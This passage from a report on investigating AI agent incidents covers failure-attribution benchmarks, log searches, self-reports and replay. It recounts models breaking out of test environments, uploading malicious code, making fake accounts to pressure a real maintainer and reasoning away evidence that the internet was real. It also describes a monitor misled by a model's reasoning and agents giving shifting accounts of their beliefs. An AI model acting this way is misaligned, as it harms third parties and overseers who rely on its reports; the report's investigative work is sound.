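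In one case, a group of agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in a company's report for the first quarter of 2024, and they chose the wrong one. An untrained model attributed the failure to a code error at step 6, while the trained model traced it to step 2, where the web-searching agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. With that file, the answer would have been wrong even if every later step had been correct.

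The best published results on Who&When in 2026 come from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*. Their method first maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps, then follows suspicious events backwards to their sources and forwards to their effects. In one run, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. The table they retrieved contained *Demon Slayer*, but the agent comparing the rankings left it out and counted five films instead of six. Because the method links the comparison to the table, it can see that the information was available and that the mistake came in when the agent used it. Deng and colleagues also ran the three original search methods with the same 2026 models. These are the results with GLM-5.2, the model that gave DeFA its best scores:

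| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA's large lead is in naming the exact step. Simply giving the model the whole log does almost as well at getting within three steps, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it did slightly better than DeFA. An answer that close is useful to an investigator who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but even the best method points to a step more than three steps away in over a quarter of cases. A stronger model may not fix this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent gain from larger or more capable models when they were simply asked for the faulty step.

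More complete logs make failures easier to locate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, noted that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. They judged that in at least 21% of its cases a developer could not reliably locate the failure from those logs. They therefore collected 220 failures with the complete inputs, the agents' configuration and a working copy of each system. With this information, their main method found the exact step in 30.3% of cases, compared with about 17% from the outputs alone. Letting it rerun the system to check its guesses raised the figure to 33.3%. When the method was not given the correct answer to the task, its accuracy without reruns fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Incident investigators usually know the correct outcome, for example that deleted tables should still exist.

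### Planted errors and natural ones

Some scores are much higher. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of runs from Who&When Pro, a newer and much larger benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers produced its 12,326 failures by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. The labels are reliable because the makers know where they put the error, but planting it can leave traces, so the higher scores need careful reading.

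Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces. In the benchmark's runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, the agent's reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 cases, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the run said. GPT-4.1, which read the runs, was right in 58.8% of them. Models trained on these labels scored almost perfectly, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

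Models without that training did not depend on the cue in this way, so the cue probably doesn't explain much of DeFA's higher score. Natural failures may be harder, and their labels are less certain. Even so, a ranking based on planted errors can lead an investigator to choose the wrong tool. On another benchmark, AFTraj, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word classifier that saw one step at a time. On planted errors the classifier scored 65.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%, but on natural errors the classifier scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. The kind of task accounts for some of this difference, because every coding failure in that test was planted. A guess based on position alone can also score well if errors tend to fall in the same part of a run, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports scores as the gain over such a guess.

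The failures in Who&When and in Chen and colleagues' collection are mostly wrong answers and unfinished coding tasks. When an agent deletes something it shouldn't have, however, it may have completed the task as it understood it. The accuracy figures are therefore only a rough guide to how well these methods would work on an incident.

### Why the decisive step is not yet a cause

A step passes the but-for test if correcting it would have prevented the harm. But the definition picks the earliest such step by convention, and it considers only steps. In the seven-step log, a credential gave access to the live tables, and correcting an agent's action would not change that credential. Nor would it fix a careless system prompt or a missing approval rule. These conditions were in place before step 1, and the method can at best identify when they began to matter.

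Some datasets exclude such causes. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent's behavior had not caused the failure. That is reasonable for studying agents' mistakes, but testing a method only on the other 88 doesn't show whether it can recognise a broken tool. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) checks for faults in the software around the agents separately, by searching the text of all 184 Who&When runs for signs of them. An investigator can do the same with a list of known error messages. In the seven-step log, a search for "timed out" would have found step 3 at once.

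The definition also leaves open what counts as a step and as a correction. Read literally, it could make step 3 of the invented log decisive, because a request that forbade the default connection would have saved the tables, even though the agent did nothing wrong there. Deng and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the step itself be an error, so the decisive step becomes the summary at step 4, or step 6 if only the agent's own actions count. For Chen and colleagues, the decisive step is the point where failure becomes inevitable. If a second agent checked commands before they ran and approved this one, the checker's approval would be decisive under their rule, because the run could still have recovered until then. Depending on the rule it applied to the same log, a company would repair the summariser, the agent or the checker.

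In some runs, correcting any single step would not have prevented the failure. Suppose an agent makes two unrelated mistakes, either of which would ruin the result, and would repeat the later one in a rerun even if the earlier one were corrected. Correcting only one mistake then leaves the other to ruin the result. This is the same problem as the two huntsmen, and a method that must always select one step will select one even in these runs. *CatchBench* (2026) makes the weaker point that a run may contain other poor steps besides the one that the labellers marked.

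Human labellers find the task hard too. The three people who labelled Who&When spent between 23 and 31 hours each, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and disagreed with one another. Later projects measured agreement with scores on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

- In Chen and colleagues' collection, the score was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.
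- *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, reports 0.78 for the earliest decisive step.
- *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 for the step in shorter runs but 0.67 in long coding runs, including some runs in which no two of the three labellers chose the same step.

In those long coding runs, agreement on the kind of mistake was only 0.38. People often agreed on where a run went wrong but not on what the mistake was, which makes it hard to count causes across many incidents. AI judges also disagree. When three of them labelled 1,496 failed runs for *ReCast*, they were unanimous on 766, or about half.

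A more direct check is to correct the step and let the agent continue. *TrajAudit* did this for each labelled step, using a replacement written without looking at the official solution. It concluded that success after such a change is evidence that the step was on a causal path to the failure, but does not show that it was the only cause. A single success may also be due to chance.

### Finding the run in the first place

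Investigators can do this only if they know which run to read. Even a company that holds all of its own logs may not know, as Anthropic's 2026 security exercises show. Anthropic began searching its logs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. The earliest incident dated from April. Members of the US Congress objected in a letter to the company that it had gone undetected for roughly three months, according to the text from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its contractor Irregular could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

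To search the records quickly for the July review, Anthropic used an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. One of them contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months, longer than any of the first three.

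Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Such a scan must find the known cases again, but this is a weak test because its designers already knew what those cases looked like. It doesn't measure how many unfamiliar cases the scan missed. The first stage would also miss an agent that destroyed something without leaving any sign of internet access. A fairer test would hide varied invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the scan caught.

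The second stage also has a weakness, because a model that reads another model's reasoning may accept it as true. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which is separate from the scan, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, apparently because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is a good reason to run model-based log searches twice, once with the reasoning and once without it.

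In other cases, removing the reasoning makes harm harder to detect. The same monitor would probably have missed the incident with Anthropic's internal research model if that model had not identified and described the harm. Anthropic suggested that the harm may have been hard to recognise from the transcript alone. People outside can sometimes report incidents that monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This did not happen in Anthropic's case, because the two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

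## How far to trust the agent's own account

In July 2026, Anthropic's investigators, like its monitor, accepted Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. The company publicly corrected the mistake six weeks later. It also published the experiments behind the correction, which show how easily an agent's account of itself can change.

### Before the action, at the action and after the harm

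The chain of thought that precedes an action is part of the run and could have influenced the action, because the model had that text in its prompt when it chose what to do. The text shows which considerations the model raised and which facts it had noticed, but the model may have left others out.

An investigator can also insert a question just before the action, as Anthropic did throughout the Mythos 5 run, and have the model answer it many times. In the invented deletion, the question might be "Which database are you connected to?" The answers show what the model can work out from its prompt, and how consistently. But nobody asked this in the real run, and the question draws the model's attention to something it may not have considered then. A correct answer therefore shows that the information was available, but doesn't show that the model used it.

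When an agent explains an incident afterwards, it works from the text of the session, or whatever compaction has left of it. By then the prompt also contains news of the damage and often an accusation. The agent's explanation may point to something an investigator can check, such as a command nobody had noticed. It is least reliable on motive, as when the Replit agent said it had "panicked".

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

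In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures, partly because it thought the models believed the systems they reached were part of the exercise. The models had often treated the systems that way in their reasoning, and Anthropic concluded that they believed this "arguably reasonably", given the prompts' false statement about internet access. It acknowledged an exception in Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company's system was real but carried on, twice reasoning that the real company must belong to the exercise.

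The July post already included some evidence against this explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities securing its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them, but the year was 2026.

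By August 31, Anthropic was describing "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment failures, but it left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the internet was real. On September 9, it withdrew its July claim, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only basis was what Claude said it believed. Anthropic explained that the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

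The company's revised view was that Mythos 5's stated belief that the internet was not real was unjustified because of biased reasoning, and perhaps not genuine. The company did not claim that the model knew the internet was real, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### Do chains of thought give the real reasons?

Researchers had warned for years against treating a chain of thought as a full record of a model's reasons. The usual experiment adds a cue to the prompt and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the cue was a cause, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests in which the cue was a pattern in the position of the correct answers, or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues influenced the models' answers but were never mentioned in their reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*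 (2026) cites similar results from Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and from Chen and colleagues in 2025 (a different team from the one that collected agent failures). In both studies, models often used a hint without mentioning it. In an agent incident, an outdated code comment could likewise influence the agent without appearing in its reasoning.

A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models against giving false reasons and against leaving out reasons that mattered. Hint experiments mainly detect omissions. If Anthropic's revised explanation is right, Mythos 5's talk of a simulation is closer to a false reason.

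Later studies found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. *Lie to Me* reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although that comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of multiple-choice questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work from 2025 suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can also be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing it long after its answer is settled.

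This suggests that some parts of a chain of thought deserve more trust than others. Mythos 5 probably needed to reason about how to register an email account in order to do it, but it didn't need to reason correctly about whether the account was real. A wrong conclusion on that point allowed the task to continue.

Training can also make a chain of thought less reliable. Anthropic disclosed in August that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. The company tries to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

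*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes testing a model's stated reason by changing the factor the model called decisive in its chain of thought and checking whether its behavior changes as the reasoning implies. If Mythos 5 acted only because it thought the internet was simulated, strong signs of a real internet should have stopped it. In Anthropic's edited reruns, only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real stopped it.

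### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. It showed separate instances of the model each tool result from the run, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. They classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated results as evidence of a real system only three times, or for about 1% of actions. It described the results as part of the simulation for 72% of actions, and didn't address whether the system was real for the other 27%.

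These figures probably overstate the bias. The separate instances had to answer the question, while the model in the run was busy with a task and could ignore it. They also hadn't read the prompt's false statement about internet access, which gave the model in the run a fair reason to doubt the first signs that its environment was real. That reason weakens as the signs accumulate, and this run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

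A similar test on Anthropic's internal research model avoids part of the problem, because it covers only the section of the run in which the model was debating whether the internet was real. Separate instances judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while the model judged 31% that way during the run. This gap is smaller than the earlier one but still large.

Questions inserted at different points in the run show when Mythos 5's account changed. Shortly after it committed to uploading the malicious package, around action 70, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. By action 250, about 15% did. The model could therefore recognise the risk at about the time it chose the plan, but an investigator who questioned it only later in the run would have received mostly confident denials.

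### How questions shape the answers

The wording of the question also mattered. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note that operators would not read, it acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13%. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. The promise of privacy may instead have hinted that the questioner expected an admission. Either way, neither rate is a direct measure of what the model believed.

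Opus 4.7's answers changed even more. When asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it answered yes in 75% of samples and was unsure in the rest. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. In one exchange, it first put the probability that it was authorised at 95%. After the follow-up, it wrote that it should have stopped, and it listed actions it should not have taken, including a request that had probably deleted a user's account.

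Leading questions can produce confessions because a model bases its answer partly on the question itself. Asking who gave permission implies that someone needed to, and mentioning a real company's production system suggests why the exercise's rules might not cover it. Training may strengthen the effect, because developers train models on people's ratings and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The confession can still be true. Opus 4.7 had no permission, but its later admission doesn't show that it knew this when it attacked. It might not have thought about it. In Anthropic's reruns of key moments, the model questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

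Models will admit to bias in reasoning they did not write. Anthropic gave several models the incident transcripts, presented as their own earlier work, and asked whether the reasoning was biased. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had written none of it, admitted bias in nearly every answer. Mythos 5 did so in only about 23% of answers about its own run. The newer models can't have been reporting their own past motives, so their admissions show how readily they criticise a text. This also casts doubt on the internal research model's confession. It conceded at least some bias every time it was told that it had explained away signs of a real internet and asked whether that was biased.

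Pressure can also make a model withdraw an admission. When Mythos 5 acknowledged that its actions might cause harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases the model then insisted that the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to at most 2%. As Anthropic pointed out, contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of belief. But an investigator can't tell from the contradiction which answer to accept, and choosing the more incriminating one would be arbitrary.

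### When the answer and the action disagree

The UK AI Security Institute's July incident allowed a more direct comparison between what Mythos 5 said and what it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it.

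Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the run's compaction summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue from the edited summary with simulated tools or asked it about the situation. With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16.

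Five other models showed a similar gap, but its size depended on the question. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the comparison often answered yes and attacked anyway. Only three showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

One explanation is that the models seldom think about harm unless asked about it. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Both explanations could be true, and either would make a reassuring answer poor evidence of what an agent will do next.

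Investigators can also look for clearly invalid reasons in the agent's arguments. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used such reasons more than any other model tested. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is equally consistent with a human programmer who uses an assistant.

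All the invalid reasons found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. This suggests bias, but some imbalance is to be expected, because the maintainer was real, which made that conclusion false, and false conclusions are harder to support with valid reasons. The comparison between models is stronger evidence of bias. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

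### Reading the model's internal activations

Since a model's statements may be incomplete or biased, Anthropic also examined its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses two adapted copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

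Both tools found slight signs that Mythos 5 had unexpressed doubts. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. Repeating this measurement on a run that really was simulated would help show how often the signal is a false alarm.

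Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers to inserted questions. It found a stable signal in 103 (about 4%) of the 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless and the environment simulated. One description read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic says this may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

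The test on the internal research model had a better comparison. Anthropic found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with the task. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. However, answers that justify continuing contain more justification, so the signal may have the same innocent explanation here. Anthropic calls the activation evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive.

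Research on the tool supports this caution. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also adds more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the tool on auditing tasks such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model. Performance on every test improved early in training, but further training could worsen some results. Both teams also developed versions of the tool that reduce these problems.

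### Rules for using self-reports

Despite its July mistake, Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than reruns or activation readings. It argues that researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and that results from the other methods depend heavily on setup and leave more room for interpretation. This is a good reason to start with self-reports, since investigators know many of their faults, but it doesn't make a model's statements about its own beliefs accurate. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify such evidence, but they could not have understood their incident without the chain of thought.

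The following rules would have prevented some of the mistakes described here:

- Write "the model stated that it was in a simulation" unless other evidence supports "the model believed it".
- Record when the model produced each statement and what its prompt contained. Ask whether the chain of thought is the original or a summary, and whether the developer ever trained the model on its reasoning.
- Start with an open question such as "What's going on?" before suggesting an answer. Then vary the wording, sample many answers and report how often each one appears.
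- Put the same question to a model that did not write the reasoning, and ask it about a run in which nothing went wrong. If the confessions are just as common there, they reveal little about this incident.
- Check factual statements against logs and other records. An agent can be right about which command it ran and wrong about why.
- Before accepting a stated reason as a cause, work out what the agent should do differently without it, and test that in a rerun.

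## What replaying a run can and cannot reproduce

To test an agent's explanation in a rerun, an investigator has to recreate the situation the agent was in. A replay runs a recorded trajectory again with nothing deliberately changed, which shows whether the investigator has succeeded. Programmers have long replayed ordinary software this way, but agents are harder to replay because a model can answer the same prompt differently and the systems around it keep changing.

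### Record and replay in ordinary software

Most programs do the same thing every time they get the same inputs. They become unpredictable where something comes in from outside, such as the time, a random number or a reply from a web server. A record-and-replay tool saves these inputs during the run and later feeds them back in the same order, so a crash that used to happen once a month happens on every replay. *Good to Go* (2026) gives two examples, the debugger rr and testing tools that play back saved web responses.

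An agent's scaffold is ordinary software, so the method works on it too. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the model's response as another outside input and saves it with the rest. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call, tool call and routing decision, which adds about 23 microseconds to each. It replayed six recorded incidents 20 times without calling a model, and the replays showed no differences. Those incidents used a scripted stand-in for the model, so the test shows that the replay mechanism works, but not that a real model would give the same responses again. For teams of agents, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also records which exchanges depended on which others.

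### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the serving software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Reusing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, should repeat the choices. Setting the temperature to zero should remove chance, because the software then always takes the most probable token.

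In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. The lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

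The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server groups the additions for each request. A busy server can produce slightly different probabilities from a quiet one, which can change the chosen token when two are almost equally likely. Even a complete log of an agent's run leaves out this influence, because it doesn't contain the other users' requests.

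The lab fixed the problem by making the server add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the server was slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

Later measurements of the overhead of deterministic serving vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at about 34% in SGLang, a program for serving models. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested larger setups with several graphics processors and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Its own method took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, because it keeps the fast calculations but stops the batch from affecting which one the server picks.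 Fixing the calculations alone doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the server's scheduler and cache can also change their inputs, as *Vosti* (2026) points out.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a switch for deterministic output, still in beta, that its developers have tested on a list of open-weight models. It also works with random sampling if the user sets a seed. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggests that this may be why people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification. If the mode was off during the incident, turning it on afterwards makes the reruns agree with each other but not necessarily with the original run.

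Customers of hosted models have less control. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 that made outputs "mostly" identical, but Microsoft warned that outputs could differ even when the seed and system configuration matched. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set a temperature.

### Changed models and a changed world

A provider can also change the model, or the system that serves it, without changing the name that customers use. To help customers detect this, OpenAI added a fingerprint to each response that changes when the company updates its serving configuration, perhaps a few times a year. Investigators can compare a saved fingerprint with one from a rerun to detect such a change, but they can't use it to restore the earlier configuration.

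Eventually the provider retires the model. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on November 30, which gave customers two months to finish any reruns. Outsiders also can't rerun a model that its developer never released.

With some recent Claude models, investigators may also be unable to give the model its own earlier reasoning. The API returns this reasoning in "thinking blocks", and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each block works only with the exact conversation that came before it. If an investigator edits the system prompt and sends the later blocks back, the API either returns an error or drops the blocks. Some blocks also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it, so an outside investigator with a customer's full log may not be able to use them. Dropping the blocks adds a second change to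 the one the investigator intended, so the unedited run used for comparison should omit the same blocks.

The agent's environment changes too. Websites add new pages, passwords expire, and companies fix the fault that caused the incident. A rerun on Replit today would start with separate development and production databases, so it would lack one of the main conditions for the 2025 deletion.

### Four levels of replay

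Investigators can choose how much of the run to repeat. Running more of it afresh lets them answer more questions, but it also creates more ways for the rerun to differ from the original.

| Level | What runs again | Main costs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back the recording | The scaffold's code only | A complete recording; almost no computing | Whether the recorded responses and results lead to the recorded actions |
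| Recorded tool results | The model and scaffold | Model calls; access to the same model | How often the model chooses the same action at that step |
| Restored snapshot | The model, scaffold and tools, on a copy of the environment | Model calls; a saved or rebuilt environment | What follows from the model's choices, as far as the copy is accurate |
| Live rerun | Everything, including real outside services | Model calls; the risk of repeating the harm | Whether the failure can still happen now |

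Reading back the recording can't test a repair to a tool, because the tool never runs. Chawla and Koul instead replay part of the run and execute chosen steps afresh. In one of their incidents, an agent was asked to trade about $1,000 of stock but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. When they sent the recorded order to a repaired tool, the tool blocked it. Testing a destructive tool this way still requires an isolated copy of the environment.

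A snapshot must include the memory of running programs as well as the files. If an investigator restores only the files, a program's memory may still hold file contents that no longer exist. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that restoring a coding environment by copying its files, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. Their system saves only what changed between steps and restores files and memory in about 2 milliseconds. At that speed, a company could save a snapshot at every step, but it has to do so during the run.

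Without a snapshot, investigators can start from a clean environment and execute the recorded commands up to the branch point, the step where the rerun starts. They then need to check that the environment is in the same state as it was in the original run. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) check this in a simulated back office by requiring every tool result to match the recording byte for byte before they change anything. This check is strict but can't detect a difference that hasn't yet appeared in a tool result.

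Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a difference of this kind in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored copies from snapshots of 24 states, using the same random seed. The copies of each state agreed with one another in every case, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. Investigators should therefore compare a restored run with the original, not just with other copies. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only that would have missed the problem.

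Whether a replay matches the original run also depends on what investigators compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the original on printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the extra mismatches under the declared settings involved only printed text about login tokens, so comparing only database changes and test results narrowed the gap between the two methods from 26 runs to 4.

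Two replays can match a run fully on those checks and still respond differently to a new action. Liu and Lu took one run that passed under both methods and added a short program that logged out, then tried to change a playlist using an earlier login token. One reconstruction accepted the change and the other refused it, because logging out had cancelled that token only in the second. An investigator who wants to know what an agent could have done next would get opposite answers from the two replays.

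### When the agent leaves the recording

Recorded tool results are useful only while the agent keeps making the recorded calls. In the seven-step log, the agent mistook the live database for `shop_copy`. If an investigator reruns the model from step 5, where it originally listed the tables, it might first check which database it is connected to. The original agent should have made that check but didn't, so the recording has no result for it.

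The replay software could stop and report the difference. That would show that the model sometimes checks the connection, but not whether it would have left the tables alone after reading the answer. If the software instead matches tool calls by their order, it may answer a query about the connection with the recorded list of tables. Chronicle raises an error when the agent uses a recorded tool more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect a change in order that leaves those counts the same.

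*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon a restarted agent departs from its recorded actions. The study had two Qwen3 models work on software bugs, then restarted each run from 30% and 70% of the way through. Before each restart, it repeated the earlier commands in a fresh environment, and 99.99% of them gave the same return code as before. Even with the same model at temperature zero, one setup departed from its original actions in 90% to 96% of restarts and the other in about half. When restarted from the 30% point, the first setup followed an average of 27% of the remaining recorded steps before diverging, and the second followed 74%.

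None of the 359 same-model restarts changed whether the agent fixed the bug. This is weak evidence that restarts preserve outcomes, because the agents originally fixed at most 3% of the bugs, leaving few successes that a restart could have undone. When Gonuguntla switched models at the early point, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still applied. Using the new model's own earlier run on the same bug to predict the result after a switch missed all three successes and predicted two that did not happen.

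Continuing a replay past the recording requires a source of new results. In a restored snapshot, the real database software processes the query about the connection and returns `shop` if the snapshot preserved the faulty default. Alternatively, a language model can generate a plausible result. This is often the only option when the run involved someone else's website or a service that no longer exists, and it can't damage anything real. But in this example the simulator would have to make up which database the agent was connected to, and that determines whether the customers' tables survive. If the simulator's prompt contains the false summary from step 4, it will probably return `shop_copy`.

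Simulated results can also become inconsistent over a long run. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns that a drifting simulator can mislead the agent, and that models playing users tend to be too cooperative. The agent may also notice that it is in a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The company was therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. Where a snapshot is impossible, investigators can reduce these problems by giving the simulator the recorded facts, keeping reruns short and marking every result the simulator invented.

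### Why an exact replay doesn't explain the incident

If a replay of the seven-step log reproduces everything, including the timeout, the false summary and the deletion, that is good evidence that the log is complete enough to account for what happened. But the false summary, the default connection and the model's failure to check are present in every replay, so the replay can't show which of them mattered. To find out, an investigator has to change one factor and compare how often the deletion occurs with and without the change.

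An exact replay cannot show how likely the incident was. If the model had a 2% chance of dropping the tables at step 6, every replay of the random draw that dropped them would drop them again, so 1,000 replays would amount to one observation. To estimate the chance, the investigator has to rerun the model from that step with new random draws. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore distinguish replays that must match exactly from reruns that need only produce the same results at the same rates, and they ask researchers to measure whichever kind of agreement their conclusion depends on.

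Canale and Soulis show how much resampling an agent's later actions can change the outcome of a run. They took 78 failed runs, all on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts, and returned each run to just before its first irreversible action. They then repeated that action and let the agent continue five times. In 16 of the 78 runs, the agent succeeded at least twice, whereas an exact replay would have failed all five times.

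## Testing but-for causes when runs vary

When Canale and Soulis reran failed agents, some succeeded without any correction. If an investigator had edited the prompt before one of those successful reruns, the edit would have appeared to fix the failure.

The same thing could easily happen with the invented deletion. Suppose the agent deletes the customer tables in 30% of runs from a given step. An investigator rewrites the vague request, reruns the agent once and sees no deletion, but the old wording would also have given that result 70% of the time. Even if the new wording made no difference, five reruns would all avoid the deletion 17% of the time, and it takes nine to bring that figure below 5%. A single rerun that ends in a deletion is also weak evidence that the wording didn't matter, because the new wording might have cut the rate from 30% to 5% without eliminating deletions.

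### Change in risk and the case at hand

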